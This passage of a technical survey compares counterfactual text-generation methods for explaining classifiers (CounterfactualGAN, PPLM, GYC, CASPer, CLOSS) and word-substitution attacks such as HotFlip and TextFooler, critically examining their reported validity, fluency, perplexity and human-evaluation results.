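| Tweets (error) | BERT | 0.154 | 0.121 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SST-2 (F1) | White-box | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
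| SST-2 (F1) | InferSent | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| SST-2 (F1) | BERT | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| SNLI (F1) | White-box | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| SNLI (F1) | InferSent | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SNLI (F1) | BERT | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

CounterfactualGAN matched the targets best in six of the nine cases. It led clearly on film reviews. On tweets it won only for InferSent, and even there an error of 0.097 means the outputs typically missed the target by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

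The F1 scores probably overstate how often the method changed a label. Robeer and colleagues drew five random targets for each text but do not state whether a target could be the text's original label. The baseline scores suggest that it could. Masked-LM failed to produce counterfactuals for most texts, yet it scored 0.43 to 0.47 on SST-2 and 0.31 to 0.33 on SNLI. If targets were drawn at random from all the labels, a program that returned every text unchanged would get similar scores, one half on SST-2 and one third on SNLI.

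On this reading, about half of the film reviews already had their target label. If the method left those labels unchanged, an F1 of 0.80 to 0.90 would mean it flipped roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the rest.

Training took an average of 17 minutes on SST-2 and 135 minutes on SNLI. The trained network then processed all 1,331 SST-2 test reviews in about eight seconds, slightly faster than SEDC. The training times exclude the search for good settings, which took 30 trials for each combination of task and model. At the average training time, 30 trials on SNLI would take about 67 hours.

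### The woman behind the counter

One of the printed SNLI examples has the premise "A blond woman in a black shirt is standing behind a counter" and the hypothesis "The woman has her hair pulled back in a bun". The white-box model labels the pair neutral, since the premise does not mention a bun. The target label is contradiction, and the methods may edit only the premise.

Only CounterfactualGAN changed the model's prediction to the target, contradiction, with a sentence that a person might have written. Its edited premise was "a big man in a black shirt is standing behind a counter". PWWS+ and TextFooler also reached the target, but PWWS+ left a stray "differ" in the sentence, and TextFooler replaced "black" with "negra" and "counter" with "counteract". SEDC and Masked-LM did not reach the target.

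The edit is less satisfactory as an explanation because it changed both "woman" to "man" and "blond" to "big", so a reader cannot tell whether the label depended on one change or both. Classifying "a blond man" and "a big woman" separately would settle this, but the method does not do so.

This white-box model is a logistic regression on word frequencies, which adds up a weight for each word and cannot check whether the two sentences agree. The label changed because "man" and "big" shifted the total, perhaps because one of those words is common in contradictory pairs. A person reading the edited pair, however, would think it became a contradiction because the premise now describes a man and the hypothesis a woman. A clumsier edit would have been less likely to give the impression that the model understood the sentences.

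The generator may have learned to apply this swap generally. For the same model and target, its outputs for a premise about a man posing on a ski board included "a girl is sitting on a ski board with snow in the background". Two examples are too few to confirm this, but it would be unsurprising in a network that minimises its average loss over a whole dataset. Wang and colleagues warn that generators of this type may do worse on unusual sentences, such as those about minority groups. They add that users cannot control which words change and that the edits are not necessarily minimal.

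### Noticeable change and minimal change

Robeer and colleagues consider a larger change in meaning better, as long as the output still relates to the original. They call this quality perceptibility, since the reader has to see what changed. CounterfactualGAN scored highest on it in eight of the nine cases. Robeer and colleagues leave the question of how much change is best to future work.

*iFlip* (2026) also compares the sentence embeddings of the original and the counterfactual, but it uses their similarity to assess minimality, so higher similarity is better. The same edit can therefore improve a method's score in one paper and worsen it in the other.

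Perceptibility and minimality conflict less than these scores suggest. An edit meets both aims if it visibly changes the words that affected the classifier's output and leaves the rest the same. Readers comparing the two versions will notice "fabulous" becoming "terrible" even if no other word changes. A similarity score for the whole sentence cannot measure the two aims separately, because replacing "blond" with "big" may increase the measured change whether or not it affected the classifier's output.

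Larger changes also make it easier to flip a label. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports an "obvious tradeoff" between flipping labels and staying close to the original in meaning. In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) found the same tradeoff with a method that masks words and fills the gaps with a language model. On long film reviews, masking 50 per cent of the text instead of 30 per cent raised validity from 76 to 93 per cent but doubled the edit distance from the original.

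Part of CounterfactualGAN's lead may therefore come from changing more of the meaning, and a fair test would compare the methods at equal distance from the original. Robeer and colleagues also chose the settings that best matched the targets, so the tuning did not favour small edits. In the chosen settings, the weight on reconstruction ranged from one fiftieth to three times the weight on the target label.

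### Human judgments of naturalness

To test realism, Robeer and colleagues recruited native English speakers and kept the answers of 196. Each participant saw 50 pairs of outputs and, for each pair, chose the more natural output or stated no preference. The two outputs in a pair came from the same original text but were produced by different methods. The originals were 30 texts from each dataset. Participants agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

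CounterfactualGAN won between 51 and 84 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the dataset and the competing method. Its share of wins was lowest against TextFooler on tweets, where it lost 26 per cent and tied the rest, and highest against TextFooler on SNLI.

The competing methods were weak. For the review about dancing and fabulous music, SEDC produced "movie lots and music", and TextFooler produced "the photo possesses parcel of cheer and amazing symphonic". SEDC only deletes words, yet participants still preferred its output in 32 per cent of the comparisons on film reviews.

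The study also did not exclude outputs that failed to change the label. A method that returned its input unchanged would have looked natural, and Masked-LM returned the premise about the man on the ski board unchanged.

More importantly, comparing machine outputs with one another cannot show that any of them is realistic as defined. That would require mixing them with real tweets or reviews and asking people to pick out the artificial ones. The study did include two questions that paired a real text with a generated one, but only to identify careless participants. It excluded anyone who found the generated text more natural both times, which was one person. This check assumed that attentive readers could tell real text from generated text, which they could not do if the generated text were realistic.

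### Later runs of the method

Robeer and colleagues released their code, and two other groups have used CounterfactualGAN as a baseline. In *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2024) ran it on fake-news headlines, spam messages and film reviews, with three classifiers for each and 100 texts per classifier. CounterfactualGAN flipped 48 to 50 per cent of the labels on film reviews, 9 to 18 per cent on headlines and 3 to 14 per cent on spam. They used the default settings, whereas the original experiments used settings tuned for each model, which may explain part of the gap in results.

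Delaunay and colleagues also found that CounterfactualGAN's texts had the lowest perplexity of the six methods they compared, but the examples they print are far from fluent. The method changed "This is one of Polanski's best films" to "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all", and added the word "earthhayaphonic" to a spam message about a quiz. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and a decoder that chooses each piece separately can easily join pieces that do not belong together.

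The perplexity scores may be averages over very few texts. If Delaunay and colleagues scored only the outputs that flipped a label, a 3 per cent success rate on 100 spam messages would leave three texts to score.

Treviso and colleagues got a different result on SNLI, where CounterfactualGAN's outputs had a perplexity of 156, compared with 65 for counterfactuals written by people. Only 34 per cent of the outputs had the target label, below the chance rate of 53 per cent. This figure may understate validity because they checked the labels with a separate RoBERTa classifier, and an output can change the prediction of the model it is meant to explain without changing RoBERTa's.

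In the same test, CounterfactualGAN stayed closer to the originals than any other method. Its average edit distance was 0.23 of the text's length, compared with 0.42 for the human edits. This is compatible with the large changes in meaning that Robeer and colleagues measured, because a small edit to the text can greatly change its meaning. For example, turning the blond woman into a big man replaces only two of the premise's twelve words, but the sentence is now about someone else.

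Treviso and colleagues also tried to train CounterfactualGAN on full film reviews, which averaged 184 tokens, while the texts in the original experiments averaged about 20 words. Training failed to converge despite many attempts, and they suspect the length of the reviews was the cause.

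## GYC and PPLM: changing a language model's hidden states as it writes

CounterfactualGAN's decoder chooses each token separately, so neighbouring words may not fit together. A language model such as GPT-2 chooses each word based on the words before it. A program can also change the model's internal vectors, called hidden states, during writing to steer the text towards a label. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this, PPLM, to control the topic or sentiment of new text. A later method, GYC, adapts PPLM to rewrite existing text.

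### One step of PPLM

PPLM combines GPT-2, whose parameters it leaves unchanged, with an attribute model that scores how well a text fits a desired attribute. The attribute model can be a list of words on a topic or a one-layer classifier applied to the average of GPT-2's hidden states. The classifier has about 1,000 parameters per label, compared with GPT-2's 345 million.

For each token it reads or writes, GPT-2 stores two vectors in every layer, a key and a value. Later tokens depend on earlier ones only through these stored vectors, which together form the history H. Changing H can therefore affect everything GPT-2 writes next.

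Suppose the text so far is "The chicken" and the target is positive sentiment. PPLM chooses the next word in five steps:

1. GPT-2 computes a probability for every possible next word.
2. The classifier estimates how likely the text is to be positive, taking these probabilities into account.
3. PPLM computes how each number in the history affects that estimate, and moves the history a small step in the direction that raises it.
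4. It repeats this up to ten times, and GPT-2 recomputes the word probabilities from the changed history.
5. PPLM draws one of the ten most probable words, adds it to the text and begins again.

The update in the third step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

ΔH is the total change to the history, a is the attribute, g is the gradient, and α is the step size. γ controls how much the formula evens out differences in gradient size. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) applies the same update to a dialogue model.

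On its own, this update would soon produce text that satisfies the classifier but makes no sense. PPLM therefore also penalises the KL divergence between the word probabilities with and without the change. In addition, it draws each word from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

p_final ∝ p_changed^0.95 · p_unchanged^0.05

Suppose the changed model gives two words a probability of 40 per cent each, while the unchanged model gives 2 per cent to the first and one in a million to the second. With the exponents used for sentiment, their weights in the formula are about 0.34 and 0.21. The second word is less likely than the first but still has a good chance of being chosen, so this safeguard is mild.

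Unmodified GPT-2 continued the prompt "The chicken" by saying that the chicken was "out on the grill". When pushed towards positive sentiment, with the same random seed, it called the chicken "delicious – wonderfully moist". When pushed towards negative sentiment, again with the same seed, it began "The chickenpox epidemic may be over". All three texts are fluent, but the last would be useless as a counterfactual for a restaurant review.

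### How GYC starts from an existing text

PPLM only continues a prompt, so it has no original text to stay close to. GPT-2 also has no encoder that could supply the hidden states for a given review. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (GYC; Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2020) instead searches for these states by adjusting them until GPT-2 reproduces the input, then pushes them towards the target label.

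The first phase maximises the proximity term, the log-probability of the original words:

L_p = Σ log p(xₜ | earlier words, H + ΔH)

Optimising every word at once failed because the gradient was strongest at the last word and too weak at the earlier words to recover them. GYC therefore starts with the first word and adds each new word once GPT-2 reproduces those before it. If GPT-2 stops reproducing a word, GYC goes back to it.

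The second phase adds a term for the target label, L_r, and one for variety, L_H. The variety term is the total entropy of the word probabilities. Entropy is zero when GPT-2 is certain of the next word and rises as it spreads the probability over more words. GYC maximises

L = λ_r · L_r + λ_H · L_H + λ_p · L_p

During reconstruction, λ_p is 1 and the other two weights are zero. Afterwards, λ_p drops to 0.02 so that GYC does not simply regenerate the original, and λ_H rises to 0.08. The original then serves mainly as a starting point. The formula lacks PPLM's KL term, so no term directly keeps the output close to what unmodified GPT-2 would write. The entropy term also rewards giving some probability to less likely words.

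### Getting a gradient past the choice of words

GYC has two ways to send the classifier's signal back past the choice of words. Which one it uses depends on the classifier.

If the classifier can take word probabilities as input, GYC gives it a mixture of word vectors in place of each word. With "amazing" at 60 per cent and "awful" at 40 per cent, the mixture is 0.6 times the vector for "amazing" plus 0.4 times the vector for "awful". As in Ren and colleagues' VAE, the gradient can pass through these probabilities, and here it then reaches the hidden states. PPLM uses a similar mixture.

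This requires a classifier with the same vocabulary as GPT-2. Madaan and colleagues trained a simple one that adds up the mixed vectors for the whole text, so it ignores word order and gives the same score to "not good, just cheap" and "not just cheap, good". The classifier may also score the finished text differently, because that text has one word at each position instead of a mixture.

For programs that need actual words, such as one that finds place names, GYC uses REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning. It samples several texts, obtains a score r for each, and maximises

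L_r = Σ r · log p(sampled text)

If "The beer is amazing" scores 0.95 and "The beer is awful" scores 0.02, the gradient mainly raises the probability of "amazing". The gradient is computed through GPT-2's probabilities for the sampled words, not through the classifier, so GYC could use REINFORCE with a black-box classifier. Dathathri and colleagues decided against REINFORCE for PPLM because it would have slowed the search.

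### GYC's results

Madaan and colleagues tested GYC on DBpedia descriptions in 14 classes, AgNews news in four classes, and Yelp review sentences labelled positive or negative, each up to 15 words long. They compared it with Masked-LM, which replaces one random word using BERT, and CheckList, a testing tool that makes similar substitutions. They also ran PPLM with a word list, prompting it with the first two words of each text.

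The table shows how often the outputs changed the label and how similar in meaning they were to the originals, as measured by a separate sentence encoder.

| Method | Label changed, DBpedia (%) | Label changed, AgNews (%) | Label changed, Yelp (%) | Similarity, DBpedia | Similarity, AgNews | Similarity, Yelp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Masked-LM | 30.0 | 37.8 | 10.9 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
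| CheckList | 24.0 | 27.3 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 75.3 | 42.2 | 35.6 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| GYC | 72.1 | 42.8 | 70.3 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The most convincing result is on Yelp, where GYC changed twice as many labels as PPLM and kept much more of the meaning. Masked-LM and CheckList do not aim for a new label, so their low scores there are unsurprising. On AgNews, however, GYC was only five points ahead of Masked-LM's random replacements.

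On DBpedia, any class other than the original counts as a success. If the 14 classes were equally common, an unrelated description would fall into another class about 93 per cent of the time. PPLM's high score there could therefore come from text that has lost the original subject, as its similarity of 0.18 suggests.

The labels in the table come from XLNet, a classifier that GYC did not use to steer the text, so they do not show how often GYC reversed the decision of the one it did use. A counterfactual explanation has to reverse that decision, but Madaan and colleagues mainly wanted to produce test cases for language software.

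GYC produced more varied outputs for a given text than the word-replacement methods did. Its outputs scored 0.87 to 0.90 on a measure of similarity to one another, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the word-replacement methods. GYC also changed the grammatical structure more, making an average of 1.8 to 2.9 edits to the sentence's parse tree, compared with 0.4 to 1.7 for the other methods.

Thirty people rated 600 outputs from GYC and an adversarial attack, without knowing which method had produced each one. They scored grammar, plausibility, fluency, change of sentiment and preservation of content from 1 to 5. GYC scored higher on all five, though Madaan and colleagues present the ratings only in a chart. The attack was easy to beat. It had turned "I am very disappointed with the service" into "I am very witty with the service". The raters did not see outputs from PPLM or the word-replacement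 methods.

### Drift and unfinished sentences

The printed examples include some very good counterfactuals and some that lose the original's content.

| Original | PPLM | GYC |
|---|---|---|
| The beer is awful | The beer is a blend of | The beer is amazing |
| The return policy here is ridiculous | The return of a legendary, but rarely | The return policy here is simple |
| The wait staff is lazy and never asks if we need anything | The wait is over - it's a real thing. You will receive | The wait staff and volunteers are always ready to offer their assistance |
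| I have a great experience here | I have the following issue with the latest | I have this dish |

GYC's first two outputs each change a single word. The other two show how a text can drift when a model rewrites it from left to right. After GPT-2 had written "The wait staff and", another noun had to follow, and it produced "volunteers", which restaurants do not usually have. After "I have this", the sentence could no longer return to "a great experience". A method that edits individual words would have left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

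Changing the topic is even harder. GYC was supposed to move "The country is at war with terrorism" from world news to a class that Madaan and colleagues call "sci-fi". It produced "The country is at war with piracy at international waters", which is still world news.

PPLM's outputs also stop mid-sentence because it writes up to a fixed number of tokens. Perplexity does not penalise this, since it scores only the words present. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) ran PPLM on statements from the US Federal Reserve, and it reached the target label about half the time. The central bank employees who reviewed the results complained most about unfinished text.

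One statement authorised transactions under a policy directive and then described economic growth as "still robust". PPLM kept the opening but replaced the assessment of the economy with a reference to transactions "in securities that are not covered by the exchange act". A reviewer noted that this completely changed the meaning of the ending.

Dobiczek and colleagues used PPLM in place of GYC because GYC had no public implementation, and they note that earlier studies had done the same. PPLM lacks GYC's reconstruction phase, so poor results for PPLM in such comparisons do not show how GYC would have done. Madaan and colleagues say the reconstruction phase takes a lot of computation for longer sentences.

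### Keeping the original in view

A later method, CASPer, replaces GPT-2 with BART, a model pretrained to reconstruct text. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, point out that BART's encoder reads the whole input and that its decoder can use the encoder's output at every word. Unmodified BART returns an almost exact copy of the input, so CASPer does not need GYC's reconstruction phase. CASPer changes the decoder's last hidden state over about 100 gradient steps and penalises departures from unmodified BART's word probabilities. Because those probabilities favour repeating the input, the penalty protects content as well as fluency, whereas the same kind of penalty in PPLM protects only fluency.

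CASPer scored 0.20 for similarity in meaning on Yelp and 0.23 on IMDB film reviews, while PPLM scored 0.06 and 0.05. Using a language model to replace single words scored about 0.30 on both. These figures can't be compared with those from the earlier GYC study, because similar word replacement scored 0.83 on Yelp there. The comparison also omits how often each method reached the target label.

CASPer had the lowest perplexity of the six methods on both datasets, but some of its text is garbled. One input review opens with the reviewer's having had "the terrible misfortune" of watching a B-movie. Two rewrites meant to be positive keep that phrase. One later calls the film "a wonderful salute wives lenders acknowledge", and the other ends "All I have to say is wow. everyone agrees." The decoder had already generated the negative opening, so it could only add positive text afterwards to offset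 it.

Some drift comes from chance, because sampling again can give different words even without a push. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) removes this variation. Sampling a word is equivalent to adding random noise to every word's log-probability and choosing the word with the highest total. The method infers noise that could have produced the observed sentence, alters the model and regenerates the sentence with the same noise. A word then changes only if the alteration, or an earlier changed word, gives another word the highest total. Even with the noise fixed, common ways of altering a model had considerable side effects on the text. The method explains the effect of changing a language model, not the decision of a separate classifier, but it could help distinguish the effects of a push from random variation.

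### Stronger steering and less fluent text

Dathathri and colleagues tested how steering affects sentiment and fluency by comparing four versions of their system. They generated text with and without changes to the hidden states, and either took a single sample or chose the best of ten by the classifier's score, after discarding repetitive ones. Human raters judged the sentiment and scored fluency from 1 to 5.

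| Version | Target sentiment (%) | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified GPT-2, one sample | 19.3 | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Unmodified GPT-2, best of ten | 41.5 | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Steered, one sample | 39.6 | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Steered, best of ten | 73.7 | 3.29 | 46.6 |

Steering alone doubled the success rate but lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Perplexity did not reflect this loss and fell slightly. Choosing the best of ten unsteered samples worked about as well without harming fluency, and combining the two methods worked far better than either alone. Steering mattered more for topics, where it raised the share of text on the target topic from 11.1 to 46.9 per cent, while selection alone raised it to 15.8 per cent. Fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.39 with steering.

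Dathathri and colleagues steered texts beginning "The potato" towards science at increasing step sizes, using a word list that included "experiment". At a step size of 0.001, the text was an ordinary description of the plant. At 0.02, it reported on a study of potato genes. At 0.05, it began "The potato chip is a delicious treat" but soon repeated "experiment" until it stopped, and at 0.1 the repetition started almost at once. Other samples collapsed at 0.03, so the limit varies.

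The word-list objective rewards a high probability for any listed word at every step, even one that has just appeared, so repetition satisfies it. One remedy is to stop changing the hidden states after 20 tokens. In a sample about a "potato chip experiment", this ended the repetition and made the text fluent again, but the content was implausible, with an explanation of how food "is converted into a drug".

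More recent work usually uses activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states instead of computing a gradient for each word. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses it to make a model ask seven kinds of question. Stronger steering made the questions fit the intended kind better, but at high strengths the score for fluency and format fell. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the benefit of stronger steering levelled off, while perplexity and repetition rose sharply beyond a certain strength. Restoring the hidden state's original length, limiting its movement along the added vector and penalising repetition cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds.

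Perplexity can also fail to detect the collapse. If a language model gives each repeated "experiment" a probability of 95 per cent, the perplexity of the repetition is about 1.05, far better than that of normal prose. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) rejects perplexity as a measure of fluency for this reason. It also reports that activation steering is less effective on models trained to follow instructions. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept to a text but failed at removing one. A counterfactual for a positive review may require both removing praise and adding criticism.

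## CLOSS: using latent optimization only to propose words

GYC drifts from the original because GPT-2 rewrites the whole sentence from left to right. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, introduced CLOSS, which keeps the original text and replaces only a few tokens. Like other latent methods, CLOSS moves vectors towards the target label, but it uses them only to list candidate words for each position, not to decode a finished text. A separate search then decides which candidates to use.

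CLOSS needs full access to the classifier, which must be built on a pretrained language model such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa.

### From moved vectors to candidate words

These classifiers begin by converting each token into a vector, called its embedding. CLOSS searches for a changed set of embeddings E′ that minimises

CE( M(E′), y′ ) + Σ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

M(E′) is the classifier's output for the changed embeddings, and y′ is the target label. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the classifier gives the target label a low probability. The sum is the total absolute change to the embeddings, where eⱼ is the original embedding of token j. This penalty, known as LASSO, favours solutions that leave most of the embedding values unchanged, so the changes tend to fall on a few tokens.

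A moved embedding usually matches no word, so CLOSS passes the moved embeddings through the classifier's encoder and then a language-modelling head, which scores every token in the vocabulary at each position. BERT comes with such a head, but training the encoder to classify text changes the vectors it outputs, so the original head no longer fits them. Pope and Fern retrained the head on the 1,000 texts they wanted to explain.

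The optimisation runs for 30 steps. After each step, CLOSS adds to each position's list the highest-scoring token that is neither the original nor already listed. Taking candidates from the whole path makes the result less sensitive to where the optimisation stops.

### The value of a substitution in combination

Some substitutions have little effect on their own. CLOSS changed the opening of one positive review from "Excellent documentary that still manages to shock" to "Very pathetic that still manages to shock", and Pope and Fern suggest that the two changes depended on each other. To find such combinations, CLOSS uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one player contributes to a team. Here the players are substitutions, and a team is a set L of substitutions made together. The team's value V(L) is how far it moves the classifier's score towards the target label.

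The standard formula, as given in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), is

Σ w(|S|) · [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of the other players, and the weights w give each size of set the same total weight. This would take far too many classifier runs, so CLOSS considers sets of only one size and estimates the value of a substitution s as

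SV(s) = (average V of sets that contain s) − (average V of sets that do not)

Suppose the text is just "Excellent documentary", each word has two candidates, and every set replaces both words. The table gives invented values for how much each combination lowers the classifier's positive score.

| | documentary → pathetic | documentary → film |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excellent → Very | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Excellent → Great | 0.3 | 0.0 |

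The sets with "Very" average 0.45 and those without it average 0.15, so "Very" has a value of 0.30. For "pathetic", the averages are 0.55 and 0.05, which gives 0.50. "Great" and "film" have values of −0.30 and −0.50. "Very" scores well because it adds a lot to "pathetic", but it would have looked almost useless if CLOSS had tested it only beside "film".

To save time, CLOSS first uses gradients to find the most influential positions, up to 15 per cent of the tokens. An 80-token review then has 12 positions and 360 candidates. Each trial makes six substitutions at once, so 300 classifier runs are enough to try every candidate five times on average. Longer texts also need 300 runs, because the number of substitutions per trial grows with the number of candidates.

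A beam search, which keeps several partly edited versions of the text at once, then builds the counterfactual. Starting from the unchanged text, it makes 15 new versions from each current one by adding a single substitution, using those with the highest Shapley values. CLOSS runs the classifier on the new versions, ranks them by their score for the target label minus the share of tokens changed, and keeps the best 15. The search stops when a version gets the target label, or fails if it reaches the limit of 15 per cent of tokens changed.

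Neither the Shapley values nor the ranking takes fluency into account. The language-modelling head is the only safeguard against disfluent text, but it treats each position separately, as CounterfactualGAN's decoder does. This can leave mismatched words, as in "Very pathetic that still manages to shock", which has lost its noun.

### HotFlip, TextFooler and BERT-Attack

Pope and Fern could not find a counterfactual method with public code, so they compared CLOSS with adversarial attacks that replace words.

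Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed their attack to change single characters. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a classifier from 57 per cent confidence in "World" to 95 per cent in "Sci/Tech". HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap in one pass. If xᵢ(b) is 1 when position i holds token b and 0 otherwise, replacing token a with token b changes the classifier's loss J by about

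∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

A beam search then combines the most promising swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words, but allowed only replacements with a similar meaning, because changing "good" to "bad" in a review should change its label. Under these limits, one or two swaps made the classifier mislabel only 2 per cent of the film-review sentences it had labelled correctly.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's scores. It deletes each word in turn to find the most influential ones, then tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each of those. A replacement must be the same part of speech, and the new sentence must stay close in meaning to the old one.

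*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) measures a word's influence by masking it and takes replacements from BERT's own predictions. BERT receives the unmasked sentence when it proposes replacements, because if the last word of "I like the cat" were hidden, "dog" would fit as well as "cat". For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack also filters out antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms.

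All these rules are meant to preserve the label a human reader would give the text. A counterfactual does not require this, so Pope and Fern removed the rules where they could. For a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews, this lowered TextFooler's failure rate from 22.3 to 12.7 per cent, although TextFooler could still use only near-synonyms. They also wrote their own token-level version of HotFlip, with a wider and more varied beam search.

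### Results on film reviews and questions

The tests used 1,000 IMDB film reviews of up to 100 words and a set of question-and-passage pairs called QNLI, in which the classifier decides whether the passage answers the question. The table shows results for RoBERTa, with the unrestricted versions of the attacks. A failure is a text whose label the method could not change within the 15 per cent limit.

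| Method | IMDB: failures (%) | IMDB: tokens changed (%) | IMDB: perplexity | QNLI: failures (%) | QNLI: tokens changed (%) | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLOSS | 4.2 | 3.1 | 72.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 92.4 |
| HotFlip | 7.1 | 5.1 | 122 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 125 |
| BERT-Attack | 6.3 | 4.4 | 78.2 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 87.1 |
| TextFooler | 12.7 | 5.7 | 93.9 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 101 |

On the reviews, CLOSS did best on every measure and changed about two words in a text of average length. On QNLI, HotFlip failed less often than CLOSS, and BERT-Attack had lower perplexity. When the classifier was BERT, CLOSS had a much larger lead over BERT-Attack on the reviews, failing 4.1 per cent of the time compared with 22.2 per cent for BERT-Attack.

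HotFlip's high perplexity is unsurprising, since it has no language model to suggest suitable words. BERT-Attack is the more informative comparison because, like CLOSS, it takes its candidates from a language model, but it does so without latent optimization. Its perplexity was close to that of CLOSS on both datasets.

Eight people ranked the outputs of CLOSS, BERT-Attack and HotFlip for grammar, with ties allowed. The test used 100 reviews of at most 50 tokens, each judged by two people, and the classifier was BERT. CLOSS had an average rank of 1.54, BERT-Attack 1.68 and HotFlip 2.50. The difference between CLOSS and HotFlip was statistically significant, but Pope and Fern report no such test for the small difference between CLOSS and BERT-Attack. The sample included only reviews that all three methods had flipped, so it left out those on which BERT-Attack failed. The judges did not rate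 whether the texts made sense or helped to explain the classifier.

### What latent optimisation contributes

Pope and Fern also ran CLOSS with parts removed, which gives the clearest evidence on whether moving the vectors helps. The table again shows the results for RoBERTa.

| Version | IMDB: failures (%) | IMDB: perplexity | QNLI: failures (%) | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full CLOSS | 4.2 | 72.4 | 5.1 | 92.4 |
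| Without latent optimisation | 7.3 | 63.3 | 7.2 | 72.2 |
| Without retraining the head | 5.5 | 73.7 | 7.9 | 94.7 |
| Without Shapley values | 9.4 | 84.5 | 7.3 | 108 |

Without latent optimisation, CLOSS failed on 73 of every 1,000 reviews instead of 42, but its text was more fluent. The same happened on QNLI and with BERT as the classifier. Pope and Fern explain that optimisation makes a label change more likely but may produce "unnatural" embeddings, unlike those of any text the language model has processed. Moving vectors in sentence autoencoders causes the same problem. Pope and Fern suggest leaving out optimisation when natural text matters most. McAleese and Keane (2024) used this simpler version when later comparing CLOSS with other methods in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*.

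Perplexity averages over the whole text, and CLOSS leaves about 97 per cent of the tokens unchanged, so even very odd replacements may raise it only slightly. In a 70-token review, making a single token ten thousand times less likely raises perplexity by only 14 per cent. The gap between 63.3 and 72.4 is the same size, so a few very odd words could account for all of it.

Part of the gap may also arise because full CLOSS succeeds on harder texts, which may need stranger edits, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. If perplexity was averaged over successful outputs, and the two versions had the same average on the texts both could flip, then the texts only full CLOSS could flip would need an average perplexity of about 345 on IMDB and 985 on QNLI to explain the whole gap.

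However, the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of optimisation. The version without optimisation takes its candidates from the standard pretrained language model, so it also drops the classifier's encoder and the retrained head. Retraining the head probably did not cause the higher perplexity, because CLOSS was no more fluent without retraining. But the encoder might have, since training it for classification could have made it worse at predicting words. Passing the original embeddings through the classifier's encoder and the retrained head would isolate the effect of optimisation, but Pope and Fern did not try this.

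A larger search also reduced failures. Widening the beam from 15 to 100 versions cut full CLOSS's failure rate on the reviews from 4.2 to 0.9 per cent, and increasing the candidates from 30 to 300 per position cut it to 0.4 per cent. Each reduction is at least as large as the one from latent optimisation. A larger search might therefore make up for removing latent optimisation while keeping the text more fluent, although candidates further down the list would be less natural.

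Shapley values helped more clearly. Without them, CLOSS changed 5.7 per cent of the tokens in the reviews instead of 3.1 per cent, and both failures and perplexity rose. A wider beam did not fully offset the increase in failures. The drawback is computing time, since CLOSS ran the classifier an average of 558 times per review, compared with 305 for HotFlip and 277 for BERT-Attack. Much of CLOSS's advantage thus comes from how it chooses among candidates, which does not depend on a latent space.

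### What fixed positions gain and give up

CLOSS has no reconstruction error, because it copies every token it does not replace. This solves the main problem with xSPELLS, where readers could not tell the changes that mattered to the classifier from the decoder's mistakes. When CLOSS changes two words, a reader can easily see both and undo each in turn to check whether the label depends on it.

CLOSS can only substitute words, not insert, delete or reorder them. It can turn "I liked it" into "I hated it", but not into "I didn't like it". Some texts have no good counterfactual of this kind. One QNLI question was "Who was the number two draft pick for 2011?", and the passage was about a Super Bowl in which both quarterbacks had been first picks. A person could change the question to ask something about the quarterbacks that the passage does answer. Limited to substitutions, CLOSS produced "Who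 was the show two draft pick for Kate?" and changed "Super Bowl" in the passage to "Super half".

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimal edits lead to simplistic changes and that larger edits give more natural and varied text. Its examples were meant for training classifiers, though, and such examples do not have to show which word caused a decision. *TIGTEC* (2023) acknowledges CLOSS's high success rate and plausible text but criticises it for addressing neither distance in meaning nor diversity. CLOSS counts the tokens it changes but does not measure how much the changes alter the meaning, and it returns only one counterfactual.

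### Labels that flip on one word or a non-word

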